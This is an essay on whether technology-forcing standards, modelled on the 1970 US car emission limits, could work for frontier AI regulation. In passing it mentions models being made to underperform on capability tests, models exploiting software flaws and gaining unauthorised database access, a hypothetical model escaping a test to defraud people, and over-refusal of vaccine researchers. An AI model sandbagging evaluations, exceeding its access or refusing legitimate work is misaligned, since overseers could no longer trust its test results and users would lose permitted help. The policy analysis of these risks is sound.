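# Can technology-forcing standards keep pace with frontier AI?

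## How technology-forcing worked on cars, and what stayed fixed

A technology-forcing standard is a legal requirement that existing technology cannot meet when the standard is adopted. Lawmakers set a deadline and count on industry to develop the means to comply by then. More often, regulators look at the best equipment on sale and require everyone to do about as well. European regulators took this approach with cars, requiring a new emission control only after it had succeeded in the American market, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006).

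Equitable Growth (2016), a Washington research organisation, called the US Clean Air Act, as Congress amended it in 1970, probably the most famous technology-forcing law in American history. It gave carmakers about five years to remove nine tenths of the main pollutants from car exhaust, at a time when it was unclear how anyone would do it. The question for advanced AI is whether a legislature could likewise set a deadline for a level of safety that no developer can yet reach, and have developers meet it. Cars are a natural place to start because the policy did eventually produce much cleaner cars, and the hearings and lawsuits left a detailed record of which parts of the target stayed fixed while the engineers worked.

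### Terms

*Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) defines a technology-forcing standard as one that existing technology cannot meet. The National Research Council uses a narrower definition, under which the technology is not yet in widespread commercial use but has been shown to be feasible in an experiment or a pilot. A regulator who keeps to the narrower definition is betting that industry can make a working prototype durable and cheap enough to sell, while one who goes beyond it may be betting on a discovery. The broader definition is more useful for AI, because lawmakers may well want a result that nobody has yet demonstrated.

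Every standard has a *target*, which consists of a named hazard, a required level and a way of measuring it. Standards differ in how much they fix beyond that. A *prescriptive standard* fixes the method, as a rule requiring a catalytic converter in every new car would. A *performance-based standard* fixes the result and leaves the method open, as a cap of 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile does. A *management-based standard* requires a firm to plan for, assess and document its own risks, without fixing the method or the result. Under such a standard, a cannery would have to work out where contamination could enter its line, write down how it will prevent that, and keep records.

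In *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007) distinguish prescriptive from performance-based forcing and class the car limits as performance-based. They also cite the policy analyst Robert Leone's caution that a performance standard sometimes requires a particular device in practice, because the regulator took the number from a prototype. Something similar happened with the car limits.

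A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-3, a system for generating text, was a frontier model in 2020 but stopped being one when newer models surpassed it. *Capability* means what a model can do when someone uses it well, whether or not its makers intended it. For example, a model trained to write software may also be good at finding security holes in other people's software. A *risk profile* is the set of harms a system could plausibly cause, with their likelihood and size, given its capabilities, safeguards and uses. A model that a company's staff use to summarise meetings would have a worse risk profile if anyone could download it and remove its safeguards.

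### Why Congress stopped waiting for a device

In the 1950s Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles county supervisor, wanted to require emission controls on cars sold in the county. The county's lawyers told him that any such rule would be void until "a satisfactory device is perfected and available on the market", in words quoted by the National Research Council. But the companies best placed to perfect the device were also the ones that would have to pay for it, and under this advice they could avoid regulation by not perfecting it.

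Federal law had the same problem. Acts of 1965 and 1967 allowed the Department of Health, Education and Welfare to limit car emissions only as far as existing technology made feasible, according to the D.C. Circuit's 1973 ruling in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*. The first nationwide requirements, for 1968 models, followed California's by a few years and led to crankcase valves and engine adjustments. The department's secretary told Congress in 1967 that the state of the art had tended to "meander along" until some regulation gave it a pull.

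Nobody could count on buyers either. Phil Myers, who headed the Society for Automotive Engineers, argued in 1970 that car buyers left to themselves would not pay extra for lower emissions, and he spoke in favour of the new law for that reason (Johnson, *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*).

In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay the development of emission controls. The case ended in a consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement that forbade the companies to share research on the subject. Vinsel argues in *Establishing the State of the Art* that the decree had the side effect of creating an information vacuum, in which nobody knew how far the technology had advanced. That knowledge is essential when a law sets a limit beyond the state of the art and an official must then judge whether firms could have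 met it.

Meanwhile, air pollution was a large problem and the existing regulatory process was slow. According to a federal inventory reproduced in Greco's *The Clean Air Amendments of 1970* (1971), transport produced about 64 percent of the country's carbon monoxide in 1968 and just over half of its hydrocarbons. The 1967 Act required states to set regional air standards and then write plans to implement them, but Greco reports that the department had approved none of these plans as of September 1970. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief Senate sponsor of the 1970 amendments, concluded that where public health required it, industries would be "asked to do what seems to be impossible at the present time".

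### The 1970 limits and the one-year escape

The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-604* (1970) set its limits on new cars as percentage cuts. Cars from model year 1975 on had to emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than the rules allowed a 1970 car. From model year 1976 on, they had to emit at least 90 percent less nitrogen oxides than the average 1971 car actually emitted. The law gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 180 days to turn these percentages into regulations and prescribe how to measure compliance. In June 1971, the EPA issued limits of 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons and 3.4 for carbon monoxide. EPA's *Milestones in Mobile Source Air Pollution Control and Regulations* lists the 1976 nitrogen oxides limit as 0.4 grams per mile.

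Enforcement followed the industry's annual model cycle. Before selling a new model, a manufacturer needed a certificate of conformity from EPA, which lasted a year at most. Selling without one exposed the company to a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per vehicle. The cars also had to stay within the limits for five years or 50,000 miles, whichever came first. This durability requirement caused much of the later trouble, because it is harder to build a car that stays clean through several years of ordinary use than one that is clean when new.

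Congress knew it might be wrong about what the industry could do, and it built in a way of finding out. It told EPA to arrange for the National Academy of Sciences to study feasibility and report twice a year. It also let any manufacturer apply for a suspension of the deadline, for one year only. EPA had 60 days to decide, after a public hearing, and could grant the suspension only on finding all of the following:

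- the suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare;
- the companies had made all good faith efforts to comply;
- the applicant had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough;
- the Academy's study and other information had not indicated that such technology was available.

When a company won a one-year extension, EPA had to set an interim limit at once. The limit had to reflect the greatest emission control achievable with available technology, with appropriate consideration of cost.

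### The first refusal

Volvo applied in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors followed within about three weeks. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, held hearings in April and rejected all five applications on 12 May.

His evidence was thin. Manufacturers and their suppliers had run about 500 test vehicles. Exactly one, a Chrysler, had met both limits, and it had done so only if EPA set aside some high readings that it blamed on engine malfunctions. No car had covered 50,000 miles. The companies had often used test procedures other than the official 1975 one, so that EPA had to convert the results by calculations that Ruckelshaus himself admitted were imprecise. To find out whether a car would pass, his staff had to predict, and the core of the prediction was a one-line formula:

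> emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The result depends heavily on the last term, the factor for how emissions change as a car ages. Suppose a car emits 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles. EPA used an average factor of 0.80 for Ford's cars, which implies that exhaust gets cleaner with age. The car then finishes at 0.24 grams and passes easily. With the Academy's factor of 2.5, the same car finishes at 0.75 grams, nearly double the limit. General Motors had done little testing of the best kind of catalyst, so EPA multiplied the emissions of a car with no converter by the efficiency of a converter tried mainly on Fords.

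### The court sends it back

The American applicants went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which sent the case back to Ruckelshaus on 10 February 1973. The carmakers, General Motors above all, had argued that "available" technology meant technology that existed on the day of the application. Judge Leventhal, writing for the court, held instead that EPA could predict how far engineers would improve a system during the roughly two years of preparation before production, a power that any technology-forcing law needs. But EPA could not override the only measured data with a prediction it had not shown to be reliable. It had left too many assumptions unexplained, departed from the Academy's method without saying why, and given no estimate of its margin of error.

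The opinion compares the mistake of granting a suspension that the industry turned out not to need with the mistake of refusing one that it did need. George Allen, an EPA enforcement official, had argued at the hearings that only the second mistake was reversible, which seems like a good reason to be strict. If EPA refused a suspension and nobody could comply, it could relax the limit later, but if it granted one and compliance proved possible, it would be too late to change course.

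Leventhal thought it overlooked how a late relaxation would hurt a company that had taken the law seriously. Ford was ahead of General Motors on emission controls, which at the time made cars drive worse. If Ford tooled up for the strict limit and the government relaxed it at the last minute to a level General Motors could meet, Ford would be left selling a less pleasant car than its rival. Some relaxation was likely if a major company failed to meet the limit, because EPA's only alternative was to shut down an industry on which, by one senator's estimate, one American job in seven depended. The court assumed that such a shutdown would never happen.

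The Academy expected a one-year delay to do little environmental harm. Cars of the 1974 model year already had to emit 80 percent less hydrocarbons and 69 percent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled ones. Leventhal concluded that wrongly refusing a delay was riskier than wrongly granting one, and that the companies had shown on the existing record that the technology was not available. He did not order a suspension, because EPA had yet to rule on the companies' good faith and the public interest. He also insisted that the court was not weakening the law, because in his view a single year of relief made it easier to hold everyone to the absolute standard due in 1976. That standard did not take effect on time.

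The court also held that Congress had meant the strict limits only for passenger cars, so they did not cover light trucks, to which EPA had applied them. Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges should assess extrapolations from engine tests. He would have sent the decision back because EPA had not opened its methods to challenge before relying on them.

### April 1973: a suspension with conditions

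Ruckelshaus held another two weeks of hearings and decided on 11 April. His decision, printed at the start of the U.S. Senate's volume of committee hearings, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), shows rapid progress over eleven months. Six General Motors cars had now completed 50,000 miles. At the end, three met the limits and two more came close. Ruckelshaus judged that models making up 66 percent of sales would almost certainly pass certification. The expected cost had also fallen. In January 1972 the Academy had estimated that each car would cost about $214 more than it would with the systems then expected for 1973 and 1974. In 1973 it estimated that a car with a catalyst would cost about $160 more than a 1973 model.

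Ruckelshaus still granted the suspension, mainly because he was concerned about mass production rather than whether a clean car was possible. The industry expected to sell at least ten million cars in the 1975 model year, and neither the carmakers nor the catalyst firms had any real experience of mass-producing catalysts. General Motors warned that it had compressed its normal procedures for buying and testing machinery. Ruckelshaus noted that he might have discounted this from a company seeking a delay, but he gave it weight because two of the suppliers expressed the same worry, even though they stood to profit from an immediate nationwide requirement.

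So he split the country. The limits he set appear below, beside the figures he gave for earlier cars and the original goals.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| 1974 federal limit | 3.0 | 28.0 | 3.1 |
| 1975 interim limit, most of the country | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1975 interim limit, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
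| Original limit under the 1970 law | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

California accounted for about a tenth of new car sales. Ruckelshaus said he set its emission limits so that every 1975 passenger car shipped there would need a catalytic converter, and every manufacturer would have to learn to make them in quantity. The standard was formally performance-based, so a company with a cleaner engine could meet it without converters, as Honda and Toyo Kogyo (later Mazda) planned to do. For everyone else, limits written in grams in effect required converters, as Leone's caution would suggest.

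### The converters arrive and the dates slip

A catalytic converter is a container in the exhaust system where precious metals such as platinum help burn off what the engine left unburned. The first generation treated only hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. Lead spoils the catalyst, so cars with converters needed unleaded petrol, and EPA had to require oil refiners to supply it to filling stations so that carmakers could comply.

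Ruckelshaus had expected most models outside California to meet the interim limits without catalytic converters, but carmakers fitted them anyway. According to the National Research Council, no new cars had converters in model year 1974, and about 81 percent had the new oxidising type in model year 1975. Manufacturers may have preferred converters because the engine adjustments of the preceding years had hurt fuel economy and the way cars drove. The cost was significant, but a report for the California Air Resources Board found that new-car prices did not appear to reflect all of it.

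The device arrived on time, but the original limits did not take effect on schedule. EPA could postpone each limit by only one year, so any further delay had to come from Congress, which delayed them twice. The first delay came in the Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act of 1974, passed after the oil embargo. The Congressional Research Service (2020) lists that act among the amendments to the Clean Air Act. In 1977 Congress rewrote the timetable. According to the magazine Resources, the new timetable kept the 1977 limits for two more years, tightened them in 1980 and again in 1981, and kept the 0.4 gram goal for nitrogen oxides only as a research objective. The binding limit for nitrogen oxides became 1.0 gram per mile, two and a half times the original.

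Each of the original numbers therefore has its own history:

- **Hydrocarbons, 0.41 grams.** Due in model year 1975, binding from 1980, five years late.
- **Carbon monoxide, 3.4 grams.** Due in 1975, binding from 1981, six years late. The U.S. Congress set a halfway limit of 7.0 grams for 1980 and let EPA waive the final one in some cases.
- **Nitrogen oxides, 0.4 grams.** Due in 1976, binding beginning with 1994 models, eighteen years late. Lee and colleagues report that the 1990 amendments required a 60 percent cut from 1990 levels by 1994, and 60 percent off 1.0 gram is 0.4.

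The 1981 limits led to a second invention, the three-way catalyst, which also cuts nitrogen oxides. It works only if the ratio of air to fuel stays within a very narrow range, so cars also needed oxygen sensors and an onboard computer. In model year 1981, the National Research Council classed 69 percent of new cars as having three-way catalysts, fuel injection or both, up from under 5 percent the year before.

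The 1970 law missed all its deadlines, but it quickly got the car industry to develop and install technology that the industry had shown little sign of developing by itself. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues find in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* that new American vehicles now emit over 99 percent less air pollution per mile than when federal standards began, though many later and tighter rules contributed to that.

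A strict standard and a deadline are not enough for technology forcing to succeed. *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005) studies the 1970 amendments and the arrival of advanced emission controls, and the National Research Council refers readers to it for the factors on which such a policy depends. Their later paper, *Experiments in technology forcing* (2007), compares the catalytic converter with the airbag, which federal regulators first tried to require in 1969 and which took nearly 20 years to become compulsory. It attributes the airbag's slower adoption to politics and the handling of the regulatory process, because the two devices did not differ enough in cost or complexity to explain it.

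### What held still and what moved

The record shows that some elements of the car limits stayed fixed and others changed, although the limits are known as a fixed target.

| Held still | Moved |
|---|---|
| The pollutants: hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides throughout | The deadlines: five years' slippage for hydrocarbons, six for carbon monoxide, eighteen for nitrogen oxides |
| The unit: grams per mile | The nitrogen oxides limit: 0.4 grams, then 1.0, then 0.4 again |
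| The levels for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide: 0.41 and 3.4 grams remained the goal until they became binding | The limits in force meanwhile: interim numbers, and stricter ones in California |
| The yearly model cycle, with a new certificate for each year's cars | The vehicles covered: the court took light trucks out of the strict category |
| The test procedure, once EPA had settled the 1975 version | The test procedure before that, which made older results hard to compare |

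The entries on the test procedure matter because the way emissions are measured can change the number in a legal limit. The D.C. Circuit gave the 1974 federal limits as 3.4 grams of hydrocarbons and 39 of carbon monoxide. Two months later, Ruckelshaus gave them as 3.0 and 28, although Congress had not changed the law and the cars were the same. The likely reason is that Ruckelshaus, as he explained in a footnote, had expressed every figure in terms of the 1975 test. The change of procedure apparently lowered the carbon monoxide limit on paper by more than a quarter, even though carbon monoxide is a substance that a laboratory can collect and weigh.

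Still, the carmakers' engineers were working on a stable problem. Carbon monoxide was the same gas in 1981 as in 1970, and it harmed people in the same way. The product changed once a year, on a known schedule. A team that began work on a converter in 1971 could be sure that the harm it was trying to prevent would be the same when the converter was ready, even if Congress had moved the deadline in the meantime.

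A frontier model's capabilities and risks can change within months, and the tests in a standard may need to change with them. The target for cars was much steadier than anything AI is likely to provide, but it was never wholly fixed. Forcing worked despite postponed deadlines, one abandoned limit and a disputed test. The questions for AI are how much of a target must stay fixed for regulators to make an industry meet it, and whether any part of the AI target will stay fixed for long enough.

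## The view that a fixed standard will be out of date before it binds

Many critics of AI regulation believe that too little of the AI target will stay fixed for a binding technical standard to work. Laid out step by step, their argument runs as follows:

1. A binding rule takes years to draft, negotiate and bring into force.
2. Frontier AI changes substantially within months, in ways that nobody can reliably predict.
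3. A rule has to name something in the technology of its day, such as a kind of system, an amount of computation or a particular test.
4. By the time the rule applies, the thing it names is a poor guide to risk, so the rule misses new dangers, burdens harmless work, or does both.
5. An outdated rule does more damage than waiting until people know more.

The first four steps show only that the rule will be out of date. A government that accepts them still needs a reason to think that waiting would do less harm, so the argument needs the last step.

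Few dispute that AI advances faster than legislation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Technology-forcing standards widen the gap because they include a waiting period by design. The 1970 Clean Air Act amendments gave carmakers about five years to comply. If a legislature had passed a similar law for AI in 2020, when GPT-3 was at the frontier, the deadline would have fallen in 2025. By then the public had ChatGPT, and developers were selling reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

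### Collingridge and Marchant

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, a government could still change its course but does not know enough about the harms to justify it. Once the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Edward Parson, an environmental law professor, explains in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that by then people have built businesses and habits around the technology and will resist changes to it.

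Collingridge's work beyond the dilemma is largely about making decisions that are easy to correct later. He advised societies to keep several technical options open so that they would not depend on any one. He did not conclude that governments should leave young technologies alone. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma much more often than they engage with the rest of his work.

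Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, was more concerned with speed than Collingridge, who worried mainly about ignorance. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he argued that technology was accelerating while legislatures, regulators and courts were, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some problems fell under obsolete rules and others had no meaningful oversight. This gap between technology and the law is usually called the *pacing problem*.

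Andrew Askland recounts one of Marchant's examples, from air pollution law, in his introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). Congress linked the requirements for cleaning up ozone to the ozone standard and made no allowance for a change in that standard, although the same statute required EPA to update it periodically. The example suggests that a law can become outdated even when lawmakers had good reason to expect the change.

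Marchant wanted better legal tools, including faster rule-making, mandatory reviews and laws that expire unless a legislature renews them. For AI he has since recommended "soft law", meaning guidelines, codes and other commitments that governments do not directly enforce. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI*, he concedes that soft law is badly flawed but says it may still be better than every other form of governance.

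### The AI Act's two misses

Critics now have a more direct example in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets duties for companies that develop or use AI. The European Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with systems designed for specific purposes, such as predicting whether an offender will commit another crime. It did not define general-purpose AI, as Emborg recounts in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023). ChatGPT then came out, and the same person could use it to draft a contract and to ask about a rash. Legislators had to add separate rules for general-purpose models, and they were still arguing over them in the last weeks of negotiation. Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, thinks the episode shows that the Act's claim to be "future-proof" is an illusion. He argues in *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) that technology can break the structure of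 a law however broadly lawmakers draft it.

In *A Moving Target* (2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht adds that the technology then changed again. He says the new rules relied partly on a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. Such a threshold makes sense if models become more capable mainly through more training. Developers then found they could also improve results by letting a model use more computation while it answers. Leicht thinks SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law, would have had trouble classifying the current frontier for the same reason.

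A threshold can also cover too much. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that as computation gets cheaper, a threshold meant for the largest developers will eventually cover small firms that may be unable to comply. But many thresholds that lawmakers wrote before reasoning models appeared would have missed those models, which were plainly at the frontier. The model may also be the wrong thing to regulate, because it changes so often. EPA certified each year's cars once under the 1970 law, whereas Ball reports that developers adjust their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, almost every week.

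Rapid progress alone does not necessarily make a standard obsolete. In 1977 Congress scheduled tighter limits on car emissions for 1980 and 1981, and lawmakers could write a similar schedule for AI if they knew where it was heading. Leicht doubts that they can predict this. Regulators could watch where companies send their computing hardware, but the same chips serve many technical approaches, and nobody could have foreseen reasoning models that way. They could also watch jobs and economic growth, but those figures might come too late after a sudden jump in capability.

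### Why an expert agency might not solve it

A legislature could pass a general law and let an expert agency update the details. The AI Act partly does this by letting the Commission adjust technical elements through "delegated acts", but Schrepel says the process is slow and often political in practice.

Ball expects a central American regulator to have similar trouble. Overseeing AI will probably require AI tools, and government agencies tend to adopt new technology late. Congress may also underfund the work. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips, has outdated computer systems and too little money, even though those controls often have bipartisan support. A single regulator would be a convenient target for lobbyists. Lawyers or doctors could press it to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work.

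Some of these problems can be fixed. Ball acknowledges that the British and American AI safety institutes, which governments set up to test advanced models, managed to hire able people. More money and better hiring would make a regulator faster but would not let it predict the next technical change.

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US under secretary for science, also doubts that mandatory safety tests before release would work. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), a working paper for the Hoover Institution, he argues that the risks are too broad, the uses of a model too varied and development too fast. But he spends only one sentence on this argument. His main objections are that inspectors cannot see what foreign developers are training, that countries abandon agreements that become burdensome, and that AI's benefits make restraint unpopular. These objections would apply even if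 AI changed slowly.

Koonin also warns that a company unhappy with its supervisors could move abroad or publish its model. The car limits largely avoided the problem of companies moving abroad because they applied at the point of sale, to foreign and American carmakers alike. An AI standard tied to market access could also reach foreign companies, but it would do little about people who download a published model and run it themselves.

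### What the critics would do instead

Most of these writers want some government action now, and transparency is the most common proposal. Koonin would require developers in the United States to document their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and let a government body see the records in confidence. Leicht supports reporting duties and whistleblower protections because they make sense whichever technical approach wins, though he considers them too small for the problem. He is sceptical of laws that take effect only once AI reaches some stated capability, because companies wouldn't know when a vague trigger applied and would be tempted to make a model underperform on the test for a precise one.

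Liability avoids having to predict the technology, because courts judge harms after they have happened. Ball grants this advantage but opposes holding developers liable when customers misuse their models. Negligence law covers harms that a company could reasonably foresee, and a system capable of almost any intellectual task could contribute to almost any harm. He also thinks the courts are an inefficient way to compensate people, since only about half of the money awarded reaches the victims. He would protect developers from misuse claims if they opted into oversight by government-authorised private bodies. They could still be sued for their own failures, for instance if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding people.

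Even without these problems, liability would be a weak substitute for technology forcing. Under negligence law, a company can usually defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. The threat of a lawsuit may therefore push it to adopt known safeguards without giving it much reason to invent new ones.

In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, proposes encouraging invention with tax credits for safety research, preference in government purchasing and public awards. One model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave pharmaceutical companies incentives, including a tax credit, to work on rare diseases. Hundreds of such drugs won approval in the following decades. The companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed how they spent additional funds. Arbel sees a similar need to redirect spending in AI. OpenAI promised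 its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured and, by his account, gave the team 1 or 2 percent.

Arbel argues that lawmakers would not know what to require because "we do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI". Congress had no proven device for cutting car emissions in 1970 either, but it could force one because it could state the result it wanted and EPA could measure it. Arbel's stronger objection is that scores on AI safety benchmarks tend to rise with general capability, so a developer can appear to have made a model safer when it has only made it more capable. That would undermine a forcing standard and also make it hard to decide which research deserves a tax credit. Arbel proposes audits to deal with this, and he sees incentives as a complement to mandates. The seat belt's history supports that view, since Volvo made the three-point belt standard in 1959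 but it took decades to become the norm everywhere.

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock come closest to Collingridge's advice. In *Radical Optionality*, they urge governments to prepare to regulate without yet imposing heavy rules. Governments would gather information from developers, build the capacity to test models, and write legal definitions that officials can update without a new statute. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost.

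### Rules that name a harm

The claim that a rule must name something in current technology fits the AI Act's original categories and the compute thresholds well, but it fits rules about harms less well. Parson argues that a new technology can cause harm in a familiar way, because a pollutant behaves the same whatever machine released it. Most of the major successes in environmental and safety regulation over the four decades before he wrote dealt with harms of this kind. The car limits did too, so no change in engines made a limit on carbon monoxide obsolete.

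A standard for AI could similarly forbid developers to release a model that gives an untrained person working help with a biological weapon, or one that breaks into computers without permission. Both dangers are older than language models and would remain if developers abandoned today's methods. Ball would get around the problem differently, by applying the law to the companies at the frontier, because he expects the company to remain a useful category for longer than the model.

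A standard that names a harm also needs a way to measure it, and a test written for today's models may not suit later ones. Parson puts AI among the "weakly defined" technologies, whose dangers depend heavily on how people choose to use them, and he warns that rules for such technologies can easily cover too much or too little. In his account, newly discovered ways of causing harm have given regulators more trouble than new machines have. Car exhaust was once such a discovery, but the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog to it in the 1950s, so when Congress acted in 1970, scientists had known about the danger for well over a decade. Lawmakers will have the same advantage with some AI harms, but a list of known harms cannot cover one that nobody has yet identified.

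### The cost of waiting

Waiting to adopt a standard is also risky, even if critics are right that one adopted today would age badly. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call this the *evidence dilemma*: governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that delay may leave society exposed to serious risks. They note that some risks that were hypothetical a year earlier have now been documented, including cases of models exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to databases.

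Singer and colleagues see California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI, as a way to ease the dilemma. Developers design their own risk management practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. The law is mostly a management-based standard. It can produce evidence for a later rule, but it does not require developers to reach a level of safety they cannot reach today. Singer and colleagues themselves say it should not be the final step. Their advisory group included Ball, who has since moved to OpenAI.

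Slow lawmaking is also a reason to start early. If a rule takes years to write, a government that waits for clear evidence won't have the rule until years after the evidence arrives. Winter and Bullock make this point about building regulatory capacity, and Leicht concedes that governments may recognise an important new kind of AI only when it is too late. Emborg accepts that technology moves faster than the law, and concludes that Europe should speed up its rules and seriously consider slowing AI down.

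The critics therefore need some estimate of how much harm delay would do. When the D.C. Circuit weighed a year's delay for carmakers, it had the National Academy of Sciences' forecast that the delay would do little harm. Nobody has a comparable estimate for frontier AI. Parson cautions that letting regulation fall behind and catch up later works only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. Some AI harms could be both, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once people around the world have copied its weights.

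## The view that standards should fix the result and leave the method open

A government that decides not to wait could try to write a rule that still works when the technology changes. Performance-based standards are the obvious candidate, because the harms they cover will matter whatever kind of AI developers build. If a law states how much risk of an engineered epidemic is tolerable, legislators do not have to rewrite it whenever developers release new models.

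Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has studied the strengths and failures of these standards for more than two decades. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) summarises a workshop that brought researchers together with officials from a dozen government agencies. Participants thought performance standards could adapt to new technology and new hazards in ways that rules about equipment generally could not. They also liked that each firm could look for its cheapest way to comply.

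To prevent AI systems from discriminating, a regulator might forbid developers to use race as a variable, but Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, point out that a model could still learn to discriminate from something that correlates with race, such as a zip code. A rule that limited the discrimination itself would cover discrimination through zip codes or any other proxy that a later model learned to use.

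The approach also suits technology forcing, since lawmakers who want an invention cannot describe it in advance. Congress's 1970 limits on car emissions specified only the result, so Honda was free to plan on a cleaner engine while most of its rivals turned to catalytic converters.

### Loose and tight wording

Performance standards vary widely in how precise they are. In one example from the workshop, a loosely worded rule would require a railway to keep trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, while a tightly worded one would require a gap of at least three feet. The loose rule would still make sense if the climate or the trains changed, but an inspector has to judge what counts as a hazard. The tight rule can be enforced with a tape measure, though three feet may be too little in a dry summer.

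Standards also differ in how directly they regulate the ultimate goal. A regulator can set a standard for the water quality of a river or limit what each factory discharges into it. People care about the river, but the discharge is easier to measure and to trace to one company. Congress took the second approach when it capped each car's exhaust emissions.

For AI, the wording that would last longest is also the hardest to enforce. A law whose only rule was "do not cause a catastrophe" would never go out of date, but it would not help a developer decide whether to release a particular model.

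### Where these standards have failed

Coglianese's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) lists four problems with these standards. Companies and campaigners still sue regulators. Some firms cheat, as Volkswagen did when it evaded EPA's nitrogen oxides limits for seven years. Others comply with the wording of a standard without serving its purpose. Regulators may also focus on one goal and neglect others.

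His best example of the last problem is the child-resistant medicine bottle. American regulators required containers that children could not open, and companies supplied bottles that many adults could not open either. Some adults then left the bottles open, which made poisoning more likely. An AI standard that measured only how often a model gave dangerous help with biology could have a similar effect if developers complied by making their models refuse vaccine researchers as well.

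There is little evidence on how well these standards work. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead searched the academic literature and asked experts around the world for a systematic comparison between performance standards and other kinds of rule, and found none. Fourteen years later, in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Coglianese still called the reasons for supporting performance standards "largely theoretical and conjectural". He warned that the standards can work poorly when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance.

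Standards that fix the result are especially difficult to apply to rare disasters. A regulator can measure a smokestack's emissions with a monitor, but it has to predict the chance of a nuclear meltdown. Even with cars, EPA's case failed in court where it relied on a prediction of how exhaust would change as a car aged. An AI standard aimed at catastrophe would rely almost entirely on prediction. How much this matters depends on the standard's wording, and the next three clauses show some of the options.

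### A ceiling on the probability of catastrophe

The most direct clause would limit the chance of a defined disaster:

> A developer may not release a model without showing that the model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in any one year.

The law would have to define a catastrophe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered a definition in a draft federal bill that it shared with members of Congress. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the bill refers to more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Under that definition, a developer would have to estimate the yearly probability of such an event and show that the estimate stays under the ceiling after a fair allowance for error.

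Testing alone could not show this. Suppose, very generously, that each test run perfectly simulates a full year of use, and that a developer completes 300 independent runs without a catastrophe. If the true yearly probability is *p*, the chance of getting 300 clean runs is:

> (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

By the usual convention, the developer can rule out any value of *p* that would have made this result less than 5 percent likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 0.01. The 300 runs therefore rule out only yearly risks above about 1 in 100, which is ten thousand times the legal ceiling. With *n* clean runs, a developer can rule out risks above roughly 3/*n*, so it would need about three million clean runs to rule out risks above the ceiling.

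A dangerous model would also have a good chance of passing. If its yearly risk were 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the ceiling, it would still complete all 300 runs without incident about 74 percent of the time. A model exactly at the ceiling would do so 99.97 percent of the time. A regulator who initially thought the two models equally likely should be only about 57 percent confident, after 300 clean runs, that it had the safer one.

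A test run covers one conversation or task rather than a year. If people gave the model a billion tasks a year, all equally risky, the ceiling would be one in a quadrillion per task, and testers would need about three quadrillion clean runs.

### A required strength for safeguards

A legislature could instead name a dangerous capability and say how well a developer must guard it:

> A developer may not release a model that can give an untrained person effective help with a biological weapon unless the model's safeguards block at least 999 in every 1,000 expert attempts to obtain that help.

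A developer could comply by showing that the model lacks the capability or, if the model has it, that its safeguards are strong enough. By the same arithmetic as before, about 3,000 expert attempts without a success would support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and a company could run that many tests.

A low failure rate would offer less protection than it seems to. If safeguards fail once in 1,000 independent attempts, someone who tries 1,000 times has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and can then share the method with others. A better clause might therefore specify how much skilled work it must take to defeat the safeguards, for example in expert hours, rather than the share of attempts they must block.

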